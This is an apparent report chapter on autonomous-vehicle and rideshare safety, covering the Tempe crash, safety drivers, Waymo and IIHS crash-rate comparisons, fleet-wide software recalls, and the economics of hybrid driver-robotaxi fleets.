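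Her fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and the instruments the operators relied on suggested there was too much water. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. The operators made the accident worse, but their inferences from the misleading readings were reasonable.

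The Tempe crash fits the idea less well. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up, and could have braked at any moment. She had far more control over those few seconds than the operators at Three Mile Island had over their reactor. But she didn't control the number of people in the car, the disabling of its emergency braking or the decision not to check the video. Her guilt doesn't settle whether the company was guilty too, and another operator in the same job might well have done the same.

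The NTSB's conclusions have drawn a similar complaint. The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. A commentary at Visual Expert argues that this blames her and ignores what the NTSB found about the company. "Ignores" is unfair, since the NTSB criticizes Uber at length in its report and traces her distraction partly to the company's weak safety culture. But headlines usually give only one cause, and the operator is the easiest to name.

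Koopman's position seems about right. He thinks people in each of his roles should be held responsible for doing the job with reasonable care, but that it is unjust to scapegoat someone whose job makes a mistake inevitable. Vasquez wasn't taking reasonable care. A driver who caused the same injuries because her mind wandered after six quiet hours with her eyes on the road would have a much better defense.

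### Safety drivers in London and Austin

On September 3, 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in electric Fords driven by Wayve's software, with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). A customer who books an ordinary Uber may get one of them at no extra cost, and can switch to a conventional ride before it arrives. LBC's *Uber and AI firm Wayve launch first self-driving robotaxis in London* reported that, according to Uber, more than 140,000 Londoners had already opted in.

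Wayve (2026) calls its trips "supervised autonomous rides", which is more precise than the "robotaxi" label used in news reports. A safety driver can grab the wheel or tap the brakes, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*, and at the launch the companies still needed government approval to operate without one. Uber's service in Zagreb, which opened in August, also has safety drivers.

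During a demonstration two days before the London launch, the safety driver briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben. A Wayve executive told AFP that this was why the company was starting with safety operators, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. That is a fair reason. If takeovers are common, the drivers should also find it easier to stay alert, though one takeover on a press trip doesn't show how common they are. Drivers in London will have plenty to watch for because pedestrians there may legally cross almost anywhere, which Uber's software in Tempe wasn't designed to expect.

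When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee it called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, away from the pedals. The monitor is still a supervisor in Koopman's sense, because she has to notice trouble without a prompt, but she has fewer ways to respond than someone in the driver's seat. She may be able to stop the car, but she can't easily steer it around a cyclist.

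How much a monitor without a steering wheel can help depends on whether stopping is safe. Bainbridge distinguished processes an operator can simply shut down from those an operator has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A taxi on a quiet street is closer to the first kind, and a stop button is enough for many emergencies. On a freeway, stopping in a lane can cause another crash, so the monitor offers much less protection. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026.

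### A job meant to end

Safety drivers are easiest to justify as a temporary stage. Simulators and test tracks can't reproduce everything that happens in a city, so someone has to catch the software's mistakes on real streets. Early software makes mistakes often enough to keep the driver in practice, and each takeover shows engineers something they need to fix.

Uber's record before Tempe gives this argument some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, passersby vandalized it. In one of the other two, the test car struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

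For most of that period each car had two people aboard, so the figures reflect the performance of pairs more than that of operators working alone. They also don't include a crash rate per mile, and many of the 33 crashes were rear-end collisions, which a test car can help cause by braking unexpectedly. Still, the record is respectable for unfinished software and suggests that the operators caught most of its dangerous mistakes.

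After the crash, Uber made the job easier to do well. It went back to two people per car, limited each to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. On the night of the crash, an alert after three seconds would have come about three seconds before impact, which might have been enough. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a supervisor might have had time to call her and end the trip.

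The NTSB fairly judged that these changes "begin" to address the problem. They address phone use well, but a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't measure whether she understands what she sees. Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so a better safety record afterward wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the drivers.

A company that wants to remove its safety drivers has to know how the software would perform without them, and a clean record with them aboard doesn't show that. Takeovers are more informative, because engineers can replay each one in a simulator to see whether the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing. Uber did this for the Tempe crash and found that its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Replays are limited, though, because engineers have to guess how other people would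 have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

The commentary from Bangor University raises the question of whether London's safety drivers have a new skilled occupation or are temporary workers. The companies' plans suggest the job is temporary, which makes it harder to justify spending much on training. Yet if Bainbridge is right, the last drivers will need more practice than the first, because they will have fewer errors to learn from.

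## Safety with and without a driver

Once a company removes the safety drivers from its cars, it starts to collect a record of what the software does alone. Waymo has by far the largest published record of this kind. The main studies of it find that Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than people do, though the size of the difference depends on who counts the crashes and which human drivers they choose for comparison.

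### Waymo's own count

On its safety web page, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts their crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It calculates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways.

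| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the differences for the first three rows, and the counts there follow from those.

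Three serious crashes is far fewer than the 58 expected, but such a small count leaves the size of the reduction uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It is a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For a count of three, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99% from the expected 58.

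Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has risen slightly as its cars have driven more miles. Its total was about 127 million miles in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and has more than doubled since. Waymo claimed 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. The percentage could have risen without the cars improving. At the current benchmark, human drivers would have had about 36 serious crashes over 170 million miles, and a 92% reduction leaves roughly three. The count may have stayed near three while Waymo drove another 100 million miles. That would be a better result than the percentages suggest, because human drivers would have had about 20 more serious crashes over those additional miles.

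Raw counts give a much worse impression. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But it also had many more cars there, and the newspaper's later *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) says the crash rate per million miles is falling. Many of these crashes are also very minor. Of the 186 that Waymo had reported in the county by early October 2026, 82 happened while its car was stopped, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury.

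Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of an expected 169, and they make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

### The insurers' count

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles. Because Waymo is measuring its own product, it helps that outsiders have tried a different method.

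*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), adjusts for a difference in how crashes are reported. Throughout the study period, robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact, while human drivers mostly tell the police about crashes that do real damage. The three researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept a crash only if at least two of them agreed that a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. This left 159 of 736 crashes, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no driver.

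Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower.

The study also helps to explain the rear-end crashes. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymos ran into the car ahead only twice, about a tenth of the human rate. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 13 times, 40% below the human rate, which suggests that robotaxis don't brake so abruptly that people keep hitting them. With so few crashes, however, the confidence interval for the 40% reduction just includes no difference.

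*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across all the companies that file reports. Among rear-end crashes with a significant injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The share of crashes in which one car turned across the path of an oncoming car was less than half the share among human drivers. The study compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data, so it can cover every company but can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

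Both studies rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to sort them and found that its classifications tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed the driverless car hitting another vehicle, the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. Human readers may be less influenced by the framing, but Teoh and colleagues had no independent account of most crashes either.

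The IIHS result is weaker in some cities and for cyclists. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and it was 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. Its cars collided with cyclists three times, a slightly higher rate per mile than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's longer record, with nine cyclist injury crashes compared with 65 expected at the human rate, suggests that the higher rate was due to chance.

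These findings don't necessarily apply to other robotaxis. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison. Cruise, a General Motors company, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco until October 2023, when one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### Which human drivers

The two counts differ most in their benchmark crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27.

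Waymo makes two adjustments that raise its estimate of the human crash rate. It assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which increases the rate by about half. It also gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars spend the most time, which are often dense areas with many crashes. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, and do not adjust for unreported crashes.

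Both of Waymo's adjustments are reasonable. A car that spends its day downtown, for example, should be compared with downtown drivers. But the adjustments make the exact percentage less certain than its decimal places suggest. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the one Teoh and colleagues use. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. Across all five areas, Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%, without the adjustment for unreported injuries.

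Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting, as IIHS president David Harkey acknowledged in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should probably use that average, since those drivers are on its streets. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs a comparison with rideshare drivers, who may be sober more often than other people driving at midnight, though some are in their twelfth hour of work.

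Waymo says there is no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi and rideshare drivers across many kinds of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Chen and Shladover included Uber drivers in a 2024 comparison of crash rates in San Francisco. That comparison covered only one city and came before most of Waymo's driverless miles. The best available evidence therefore does not compare driverless cars with ride-hailing drivers, which is the comparison this report needs.

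A less persuasive criticism is that the comparison mostly shows the value of new cars with automatic emergency braking, a view that Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) attributes to some critics. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Emergency braking alone also couldn't produce a reduction this large. By Waymo's account, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight.

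Speed and time of day are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and serious injuries are less likely on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which may mean that Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Mileage by speed limit or hour isn't available for either group, so the two effects could partly cancel out, or one could be much larger.

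### Empty cars

A rideshare car always has a driver in it, but a robotaxi is often empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody aboard when they crashed. An empty car has no occupants who could be injured, so Waymo could have fewer injury crashes without driving any better.

Jang estimated how much empty robotaxis affect the comparison of crash severity. Among crashes above the same severity threshold, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human-driven cars and 28% of those with robotaxis. The robotaxi figure rises to 44% when only cars carrying passengers are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This correction is rough because occupied robotaxis may run on different routes and at different hours.

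Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole drop in injuries. Waymo also counts injuries to people outside the car, and an empty robotaxi is as dangerous to them as an occupied one.

Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk is a benefit unless robotaxis add traffic. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This understates its case. If its cars have 18% of the human injury-crash rate, they could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replace before the number of crashes rose. But this applies only when they replace human driving, and a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds car miles without replacing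 any.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Waymo says it combines deaths with serious injuries because it hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. The mileage needed is fairly easy to calculate.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who cause r deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently, the chance that the fleet drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn). For a clean record to count as evidence at 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

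e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, made this calculation using the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the result to 224 million miles. Waymo has now driven farther than either distance.

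But the formula applies only to a record with no deaths, and driverless Waymos have been in at least three fatal crashes. In January 2025 a collision in San Francisco involving at least five vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killed one person. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. A passing car then hit the motorcyclist and left the scene, according to the federal report quoted in *Data*, an article about Waymo's record in Phoenix. In August 2026 a crash in Dallas involving a Waymo killed a pedestrian. The Los Angeles Times says Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three.

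The first two crashes are probably two of the three that Waymo counts as "serious injury or worse." Its rates for each city imply two such crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Each fatal crash raises the mileage needed. The national rate also can't be compared directly with a robotaxi company's record, because the national rate counts deaths and the company's record counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes, and one death often involves two or more vehicles. In the data Teoh and colleagues collected, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. The table gives the mileage required to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet does better than each rate.

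| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with two fatal crashes, slightly fewer miles than the fairer measure required. The Dallas crash raised the requirement to 352 million miles.

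The Waymo seems to have been blameless in each of these crashes, but if they are left out, blameless drivers must also be left out of the human benchmark. If half the drivers in the benchmark were blameless, the rate would drop to 1.1, and a clean record would need to cover about 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven.

Passing any of these totals would show only that the fleet is less deadly than the benchmark, perhaps by a little. The result would also apply to past software, because Waymo pools the miles from every version and changes the software often. Nearly all of the miles are on city streets without snow, so they are weak evidence about safety on freeways, where people drive much faster. The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same program.

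### Assaults

Crash rates also leave out harm that people in the car do to each other. Uber's US safety reports cover five categories of sexual assault, from unwanted kissing to rape, and list 12,522 cases for 2017 through 2022. In *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (2025), Emily Steel of the New York Times used sealed court records to report that Uber had received complaints of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips in the same six years.

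Uber told the newspaper that about three-quarters of the complaints were about less serious behavior, such as flirting or commenting on someone's appearance, and that it provided 6.3 billion trips in that period. That is one complaint for about every 15,700 trips, and one case in the published categories for every 500,000. Waymo now provides about 500,000 rides a week. At Uber's rates, that many rides with human drivers would lead to about 32 complaints a week, including one in the published categories.

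Those figures include assaults on drivers by passengers, and removing the driver protects both. Some victims never report an assault, so the true rates are higher. Assault between driver and passenger is the one rideshare danger that a robotaxi removes almost entirely, however well its software drives. A robotaxi doesn't protect a passenger from a stranger in a shared ride or from someone who blocks the car in the street, and no driver is there to help.

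### Separate mistakes and shared ones

Human drivers mostly fail independently. If one falls asleep in Phoenix, a driver in Atlanta is no more likely to do so. Some occasions, such as New Year's Eve, raise the risk for many drivers at once, but no single cause makes every driver in a city misread the same sign. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them.

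Two fleets can therefore average the same number of mistakes per day but have very different worst days. If 4,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 4,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any day, they make one such mistake a day on average, and more than five on fewer than one day in a thousand. If 4,000 robotaxis share a fault that appears on one day in 4,000 and makes every car commit the same mistake, they also average one a day, but all 4,000 mistakes happen on the same day. Someone who watched both fleets for a year would most likely conclude that the robotaxis never make this mistake.

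Real faults are less extreme, because a fault affects only the cars that encounter the situation that triggers it. The school-bus violations and the San Francisco blackout both showed that one situation can affect many cars. Waymo had a series of other incidents in 2026.

In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the fault.

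In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes how one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

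Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that the car sped up in a construction zone with police nearby. He remembered telling his fiancée, "We're dead." The car eventually left the highway.

Waymo stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 cars, all of which it believed had the defect. New software was supposed to recognize construction zones better and slow down in them. As part of the remedy, Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

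By November, Waymo's cars were again entering construction zones. After incidents on November 5 and 6, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused freeway rides everywhere else. On November 20 it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

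In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that these faults involve temporary rules that no sign displays. A police officer who weaves across a freeway to slow traffic is setting such a rule. Hogan was confused the first time he saw this, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, whereas the Waymo tried to drive past. People constantly make up such rules with each other by waving or making eye contact, and software has to learn many of them. His explanation fits the police cases well, but it doesn't excuse driving past ramp-closure signs.

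### Hazards that crash data miss

A state called these cars an imminent hazard on freeways a few months after an independent study found them safer than human drivers. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the institute's includes freeways, so the cars' good record on city streets is not an argument against the ban, which in turn casts little doubt on that record.

Crash data and recall reports also measure different things. A car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody, as Waymo says happened in November, does not count toward a crash rate, although it may have endangered workers. The article on Phoenix notes that NHTSA's crash data contained no incidents there involving freeway construction, but Waymo's recall report describes six in April alone.

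Koopman complains more broadly, according to Infobae, that companies can use safety dashboards as publicity that plays down strange cases and traffic jams. The recall reports partly address this, since Waymo has to file them and they describe events its dashboard leaves out. But they appear only after the company or a regulator has recognized a pattern. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require standard mileage reports from every operator, which would make crash rates easier to check but still wouldn't count near misses.

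### One update for every car

Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo began sending out the construction-zone fix on June 16, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by June 29. No one could retrain 3,871 rideshare drivers in two weeks and be confident that all of them would remember the lesson. Waymo can also withdraw its whole fleet from a type of road, as it did in May and November, whereas a company or a state can't keep drunk drivers off the freeways by asking them to stay away.

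A fast update helps only if the fix works. All the cars had the June update well before November, and California's regulators pointed out that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. An update can also introduce a fault, as the one behind the school-bus recall did. Waymo could limit that risk by trying each new version on a small part of the fleet first, but a fault that appears once in ten million miles would probably not show up in such a trial.

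By late November Waymo had sent out its fix for intersections with manual traffic control. It was still working on a fix for closed freeway lanes, and its freeway service remained suspended. California says it will review the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Freeway tests with safety drivers might provide that evidence, but another few million miles on city streets won't.

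## Why planners often judge the human-in-the-loop design more realistic

A robotaxi can have a better safety record than human drivers and still be a poor basis for a city's transport plan. Planners also have to know whether anyone can run the service there and what it would cost. "Planners" here includes transport authorities, companies that run ride services, regulators, and researchers who forecast the effects of automation.

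When planners call a design realistic, they usually mean some mixture of four things: a company can build it now, the law permits it, people can afford it, and a city can back out if it goes badly. A rideshare meets all four conditions almost everywhere. Robotaxis can be built and are legal in some cities, but their costs are still uncertain. Backing out is only partly possible. A company can take its driverless cars off the road in an afternoon, but it can't recover all the money it spent on them, and drivers who have found other work may not return.

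The best-known skeptic is Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026), he expects autonomous vehicles to make up half of new vehicles only in about 2045, and half of all vehicles on the road in about 2060. The World Economic Forum, in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), asked for decisions based on "realistic expectations" and said forecasts had tended to be too optimistic. In its summary, *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead*, the forum expects large robotaxi fleets to remain limited to select cities for the next decade.

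No survey seems to show how common this view is among planners. The American Planning Association cites a 2025 study in which 93% of US cities were preparing to integrate autonomous vehicles by 2030. In Washington, D.C., for example, the transport department (DDOT) interviewed cities, states and operators for its *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026). But a city can prepare for robotaxis and still expect people to drive most of its taxis. Some people in the field are much more confident about autonomous vehicles. Transport Leaders Club's *Autonomous Vehicles Are Coming* (2025), a newsletter for transport managers, predicts that safety "will cease to be an issue".

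The argument for planning around human drivers has five premises:

1. People can handle situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. The drivers, cars and licenses already exist.
3. The supply of drivers can follow demand.
4. The law already says who is responsible when a person drives.
5. Forecasts of full autonomy have run late.

### Situations nobody listed

Litman asks the reader to imagine a warning about teenagers in zombie kangaroo costumes. Most drivers would understand the risk because they were once playful teenagers. He thinks a computer "would be flummoxed" because its database is unlikely to include such a case. The car might treat the teenagers as injured crash victims or a riot, or stop and wait for human instructions.

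However, the car only has to detect something the size of a person near the road, slow down and leave room. Understanding the costume helps a driver predict what the teenagers will do next, but much of the safety comes from caution. Stopping to wait for instructions is also less of a failure than Litman suggests, because robotaxis already do it, and each of Waymo's remote agents covers dozens of cars. People's ability to deal with surprises is a good reason to keep them available, but it doesn't require a person in every car.

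Litman also estimates that vehicles limited to certain conditions may reach 80% to 90% of the places their users want to go, and says each further gain is harder. He cites a 2020 paper by John Leonard, David Mindell and Erik Stayton. Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, argued in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that engineers should aim for good cooperation between people and machines instead of full autonomy. A car that can't make one trip in ten would be very frustrating for someone who owns no other car. This limit matters much less in ride-hailing, because passengers can book a human driver for trips outside the robotaxi's area.

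*Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), Uber's white paper on how cities should introduce driverless cars, notes that when people take tens of millions of trips a day, events that occur on one trip in a million happen daily. But a small remote staff can handle rare events that come one at a time. At Waymo's 500,000 rides a week, such an event would come up about every two weeks.

Remote staff are much less help when one event affects every car at once, as in the San Francisco blackout or the fleet-wide outage in Wuhan that Uber also cites. Each rideshare car has its own driver to work out what to do. The argument for keeping a human in the loop is therefore strongest for blackouts, storms and evacuations, which are also when a city most needs reliable transport.

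### Drivers and cars that already exist

Uber operates in more than 15,000 cities. To open in another, it mostly has to attract drivers, who bring their own cars. A robotaxi company has to buy cars, map streets, find a depot, install chargers and hire people to run it all. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that spending on vehicles and labor makes robotaxi companies more like traditional taxi firms than like Uber.

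Uber says that 8,000 of the American cities it serves "likely won't be workable" for driverless cars in the foreseeable future. It doesn't explain how it got this number. Many of these places are presumably small towns, where a robotaxi might spend most of the day parked.

Getting permission also takes time, because a robotaxi company needs approval place by place, while an American driver's license is valid in every state. In June 2025 Waymo planned to open a driverless service in Washington in 2026 (*Uber and Waymo launch autonomous ride service in Atlanta*, Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025). In 2026 it was still testing there with trained people behind the wheel.

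Litman adds that new vehicle technology normally takes three to five decades to reach 90% of vehicles, because it appears first on expensive models and people keep their old cars. By his count, automatic transmissions took about 50 years to go from first sale to saturation, and airbags took 25, even with a federal mandate.

This history is a better guide to private cars than to taxis, because millions of households decide separately when to replace a car, while one company can decide to replace a whole fleet. Waymo's fleet grew by about 50%, from 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 to 4,488 at the end of November. Uber also estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, mainly because most drivers work part-time and a robotaxi is available for most of the day.

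A company that wanted to match Lyft with driverless cars might find buying the cars less of an obstacle than building depots and getting permission to operate in every city Lyft serves, which would probably take much longer. *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Tesla says its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, costs less than $30,000 to make, and that Baidu gives a similar figure for its current robotaxi in China. If each car gave 16 rides a day, the company would need about 190,000 cars to match Lyft's 21 million rides a week. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $5.6 billion, roughly a third of the $16 billion that Waymo raised from investors in February 2026.

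### Peak demand and idle cars

Demand for rides rises at rush hour and when bars close. Drivers can work those hours and then go home, while a robotaxi costs its owner money all day, whether or not anyone wants a ride.

Suppose a robotaxi has fixed costs of $150 a day, such as depreciation, insurance and depot space, and each trip costs $10 less than the same trip with a driver. The car must then make 15 trips a day to break even. A car that makes 25 trips saves $250, which is $100 more than its fixed costs. A car that the company needs for only six rush-hour trips saves $60, which is $90 less than its fixed costs.

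Suppose a city needs 100 cars throughout the day and 300 at rush hour. The 100 cars that run all day make 25 trips each, and the 200 added at rush hour make six each.

| Fleet | Daily result compared with using only drivers |
|---|---|
| 300 robotaxis | 100 × $100 − 200 × $90 = a loss of $8,000 |
| 100 robotaxis, with drivers at rush hour | 100 × $100 = a gain of $10,000 |

The mixed fleet does best, even though robotaxis are cheaper per trip. This is the core of Uber's case for what it calls a hybrid network. Uber argues that drivers can meet peak demand without "permanent overcapacity", while a company with only robotaxis has to own enough for its busiest hour.

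Commuting makes peak demand harder to serve. In OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi eléctrico abaratará el coste por viaje hasta en un 60%*, Sten Elling Tingstad Jacobsen, who studied robotaxi fleets at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explains that everyone wants to go downtown in the morning, so cars have to drive back empty for the next passenger, and that electric cars also need time to charge. Human-driven cars run back empty too, but their drivers pay much of the cost.

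The example depends heavily on its two invented figures. If fixed costs fell to $60 a day, six trips would cover them. A $30,000 car that lasts five years loses about $16 in value a day, which would leave $44 for insurance, chargers, depot space and everything else. The saving per trip may also be larger at rush hour, because drivers can demand the most pay then. If each peak trip saved $25 instead of $10, six trips would cover the original $150.

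Drivers may also not show up when they are needed. If robotaxis take most of the steady work, drivers are left with a few busy hours and a lot of waiting. Uber says that 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week, so many people do want short shifts. But those drivers can work at any time of day, not just at the peaks. Uber also reports that drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, who compete with separate robotaxi networks, spent less of their time on trips and earned less per hour last year. A company that relies on drivers for its peaks may have to pay them more.

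Waymo's cars averaged about 19 rides a day in February 2026. If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week with its late-November fleet, the average was closer to 16. The decline may mean only that some new cars were not yet in service, but a robotaxi business can't sustain it for very long.

### What driverless rides cost now

Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes it in a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026. The division lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, as Hong (2026) notes in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. A year earlier it lost $1.43 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Its loss grew by 43% while its revenue grew by 8%.

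At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo gives about 6.5 million rides a quarter. If Waymo accounted for the division's whole loss, it would be losing $315 per ride. The real figure must be lower, since the division includes other businesses, such as internet service. Much of the money also goes into research and new cities, so one more ride costs Waymo far less than the average. Even so, Uber seems right that lower prices from automation are "not yet true today".

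The Chinese motoring column *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业* (AutocarMax, 2026) relays more detailed estimates for Baidu's robotaxis from the broker Shenwan Hongyuan. All figures are in yuan, and the costs, income and result are per car per day.

| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | Seventh generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | 480,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Energy | 90 | 90 | Not given |
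| Labor | 230 | 77 | Not given |
| Depreciation and maintenance | 255 | 127 | Not given |
| Total cost | 575 | 294 | 254 |
| Income | 240 | 288 | 320 |
| Result | −335 | −6 | +66 |

Between the fifth and sixth generations, the labor cost fell by more (153 yuan) than depreciation and maintenance did (128 yuan), though the car's price gets most of the attention. The new labor cost is a third of the old one, which fits a rule AutocarMax mentions that requires at least one remote safety operator for every three cars.

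The profit in the last column also depends on higher fares. The broker assumes that passengers pay 1.5 yuan per kilometer in the oldest cars and 2 yuan in the newest. At 1.5 yuan, the seventh-generation car would lose 14 yuan a day. These projections are weaker evidence than audited accounts, but they suggest that the cheapest robotaxis are close to breaking even.

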